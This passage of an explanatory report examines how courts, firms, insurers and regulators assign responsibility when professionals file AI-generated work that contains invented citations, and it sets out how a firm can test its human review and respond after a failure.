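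Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. Rollo filed a correction the next day. The judge, Lori Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that Rollo had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, the brief still cited a case on the personal use of company money for a general claim about company managers' financial interests, though the case contains no such claim.

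The junior attorney and the paralegal could have caught the errors, and Rollo had two chances to catch them. His second failure is harder to excuse, because by then he knew which passages to check. Will ordered him to explain who had entered the prompts, how the AI's text got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he had read the cases before correcting it. The firm had to produce its AI policies and show how it had communicated them. In November, Will fined Rollo $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

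Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, responded better to a similar failure. It filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026, and the opposing firm pointed out errors in it (Global Legal Post, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*). The partner in charge learned of the errors on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday (Above the Law, 2026). He admitted in the letter that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that a second review had missed the invented citations (Carrier Management, 2026).

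Outsiders found the errors in all three cases, but the public rarely hears about errors that a firm catches itself.

### What 2,184 court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin's public database lists court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI, mostly citations. It contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill. Of the US decisions, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 in December 2025.

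Penalties range from a warning to more than $110,000, a figure that includes legal fees. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the entries involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. In Canada, one lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the most any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Non-financial penalties can be more damaging. A US appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge barring a lawyer from representing his clients in the case.

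The database does not show how common such errors are. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court discusses the use of AI and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors in work that never reached a court, such as a lease memo or Deloitte's report.

The total number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. Vaquill counted 361 decisions involving American lawyers in 2026 up to October. If American lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings in that period, there would be about one decision for every 2,800 filings, or one for every 28,000 if they made ten million.

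Trends are also hard to read. The number of cases involving American lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in part of 2026, yet Charlotin has said that they became less common worldwide in 2026. Both could be true, because the American figures cover only one country and courts often rule months after a filing. For example, Rollo's brief was ten months old when Will fined him.

The database can also give a misleading picture of who makes mistakes. Stanford CIS examined 114 of the American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were small or had a single lawyer. Small firms may check less carefully, but they may also file more of the cases, or large firms may correct more errors before a judge rules on them. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a collection that includes suspected and disputed errors and can't be used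 to compare error rates between groups.

### Who answers

The professional who signs the work usually answers for it first. Will held that lawyers cannot delegate their duty to make reasonable enquiries to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

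Other lawyers on the case may also be responsible. A Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. In *Ayinde*, the High Court in England warned that leaders of legal organisations can also expect questions about the measures they took.

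Under the Delaware court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Brinsa reports that Will accepted the safeguards at Rollo's firm as exceptional. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training. The decision was generous, because the man leading the firm's work on AI had not done the checking the policy required. Other firms shouldn't rely on the same result, particularly in a negligence claim, where an employer is normally liable for its employees' mistakes even if it told them to be careful.

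AI suppliers rarely answer to the client. Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, expect courts to ask whether an auditor used a tool appropriately. They think liability is unlikely to move to the supplier, whose standard terms will probably exclude it, but accept that this is untested. National Magazine (2026) objects that every institutional response to invented citations in Canada has targeted the people using AI, not the companies that make it. Alys Jones reports in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the accountancy body ICAEW wants a clearer division between developers' and users' responsibilities.

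Relying on a reputable supplier can still count in a professional's favour. Charlotin's database includes a California case in which a lawyer cited a non-existent decision that came from Bloomberg Law. The judge imposed no penalty because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. But Vaquill quotes another US court as warning that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

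### Whether a record of review helps in a negligence claim

A client who sues a professional for negligence in England must generally prove that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession and caused a loss. A careful professional can miss something without being negligent. McNerlin and colleagues point out that the record will show a person approved the output, but the harder question is whether that person had a realistic chance of finding the error.

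A record can therefore help either side. Suppose the buyer of 12 Mill Street sues over a mistake in the report on the building's income:

| What the firm's records show | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Someone clicked "approved" 40 seconds after opening the summary | Helps the client, because nobody could have read four leases in that time |
| Helen Marsh read every lease and explained her corrections, but missed an obscure term | Helps the firm show that she took care, but also proves that she had the term in front of her |
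| Marsh found that a deed was missing and warned the client in writing | Helps the firm, especially if the loss came from that deed |
| Tests showed that surveyors missed most omitted deeds, and the firm changed nothing | Helps the client, because the firm knew that its check did not work |
| Nothing | Leaves Marsh relying on her memory, perhaps years later |

The second case is the difficult one. Marsh's note that she read the lease makes her position worse if any competent surveyor reading it would have noticed the term. If many would have missed the term, the note may be her best evidence, because without it the client could argue that she had never opened the lease.

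A firm that doesn't test its reviewers will probably let more errors through, and a judge may ask why it never found out whether its review worked. Bad test results could become evidence, but acting on them and recording what changed protects the firm better than not testing.

Regulators will also ask for records. Jones and Highley expect the FRC, when it investigates an audit, to ask how the firm chose and tested the tool and why the team trusted the results. Rollo's firm benefited because it could show its policy and training. Those records did not help Rollo, because the account of how he prepared the brief showed that he had not checked it.

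### What insurers ask and exclude

Professional indemnity insurance pays claims against a firm for negligent work. Lawyer Ex Machina's *Happy Thanksgiving 2025* (2025) reported that by November 2025 several large insurers in the United States were seeking to exclude liability arising from AI. McNerlin and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the American exclusions were broader than most policyholders expected. Similar concerns were emerging in the UK, but exclusions were not yet standard there. A firm should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers errors in AI output that staff miss.

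Many policies are "claims made", which means that the policy in force when the client claims pays, rather than the one in force when the mistake happened. If a surveyor misses a rent review in 2026 and the landlord claims in 2033, the firm needs cover in 2033. By then its insurer may have excluded AI, even though the 2026 policy did not.

McNerlin and colleagues say underwriters need to consider whether a firm has worked out who is responsible for verification and how long its errors will take to surface. A firm can answer with its AI register, its control statements and the results of its seeded-error tests. It should write "a human reviews all AI output" on the application only if that is true. Under UK law, an insurer given a misleading account of the risk may be able to reduce or refuse payment.

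### Blaming the nearest person

The person closest to an error may not have been able to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators blamed the operators, although a control panel light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

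In a professional firm, this could happen to an associate who has to approve forty memos a day with a tool she didn't choose. The paralegal is a better example than Rollo, who chose the tool and could have read the cases. In his first letter to the court, Rollo attributed the failure to the paralegal's review. In a Colorado case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer falsely blamed an intern for invented citations.

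Wilson and colleagues similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". They call its loose use "humanwashing", after greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person does. They argue that the metaphor came from remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such loop. Drawing on Green's criticism of government oversight policies, they add that the law can encourage vague claims. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to mention a human without explaining what that person did.

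They test a claim of human control by asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence supports the claim. A consultancy that advertises "human-in-the-loop AI" fails if it can't answer. A surveying firm that promises a surveyor reads every lease has a good answer if it can report how many planted errors its surveyors catch.

The main reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible, or nobody will pay for checking. If a firm could blame the software, it would have little reason to spend 100 hours a month reviewing dates. Naming a professional also gives her a reason to refuse work she can't check properly.

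This reply is convincing only if whoever controls the time and the budget bears the cost of an error. Suppose surveyors' time costs £100 an hour. Under Lijo's model, halving the surveying firm's review time saves £5,000 a month and lets five more wrong dates through. The firm loses money if each wrong date costs it £20,000 in compensation, but it keeps the full saving if the only consequence is a fine that the surveyor pays herself. A named surveyor therefore needs the power to demand more time, and the partner who sets her workload should share responsibility for errors with her.

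### After a failure

Suppose a landlord tells the surveying firm that its lease tool missed a later deed, and that the deed's deadline for raising the rent has passed. The firm should suspend the tool for that kind of lease, save the logs, prompts and original outputs, and make sure nobody edits the job file. It should also tell its insurer promptly, because many policies require early notice and forbid the firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent.

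The firm then has to find other clients with the same problem. At 1,000 dates a month, rechecking all 9,000 dates from nine months of use would take 2,250 hours at 15 minutes each. If the records show that 600 files include a later deed, and that surveyors opened it in 450 of them, the firm can start with the other 150, which would take less than 40 hours. It should first check leases whose deadlines haven't passed, because those clients can still act. It should also sample the remaining files, in case a deed is missing or a surveyor misread one.

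Repeating the failed check would probably miss many of the same errors, so the surveyors should search for later deeds separately. Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked all its filings in the bankruptcy case and found no other errors it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

Clients need to know what went wrong, how it affects them and what they can still do. The firm should also suggest they take independent advice, since its interests may now conflict with theirs. It can give them the facts without admitting liability, and it shouldn't delay an urgent warning while lawyers discuss the wording. If the error is in a court filing, the court and the other side need to know as well. Vaquill quotes a US appeals court's instruction to alert them immediately and disclose the source of the error. The same court said its six-month suspensions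 might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected their brief.

Someone has to return to the original lease or judgment to correct the work. Rollo's deleted quotation marks show what can happen otherwise. In an Oregon case, lawyers removed invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, and the judge called this a cover-up. A colleague who did not do the original review should check the correction.

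Finally, the firm should change the control that failed. More training may not help. Brinsa reports that Will did not send Rollo on an AI ethics course because Rollo had already taken several and taught the subject at his firm. A law firm in that position could instead require the signing lawyer to open every cited case after the last edit, and have its software block the filing until she has recorded doing so. The surveying firm should not use the tool on those leases until tests with deliberately planted errors show that its new check works.
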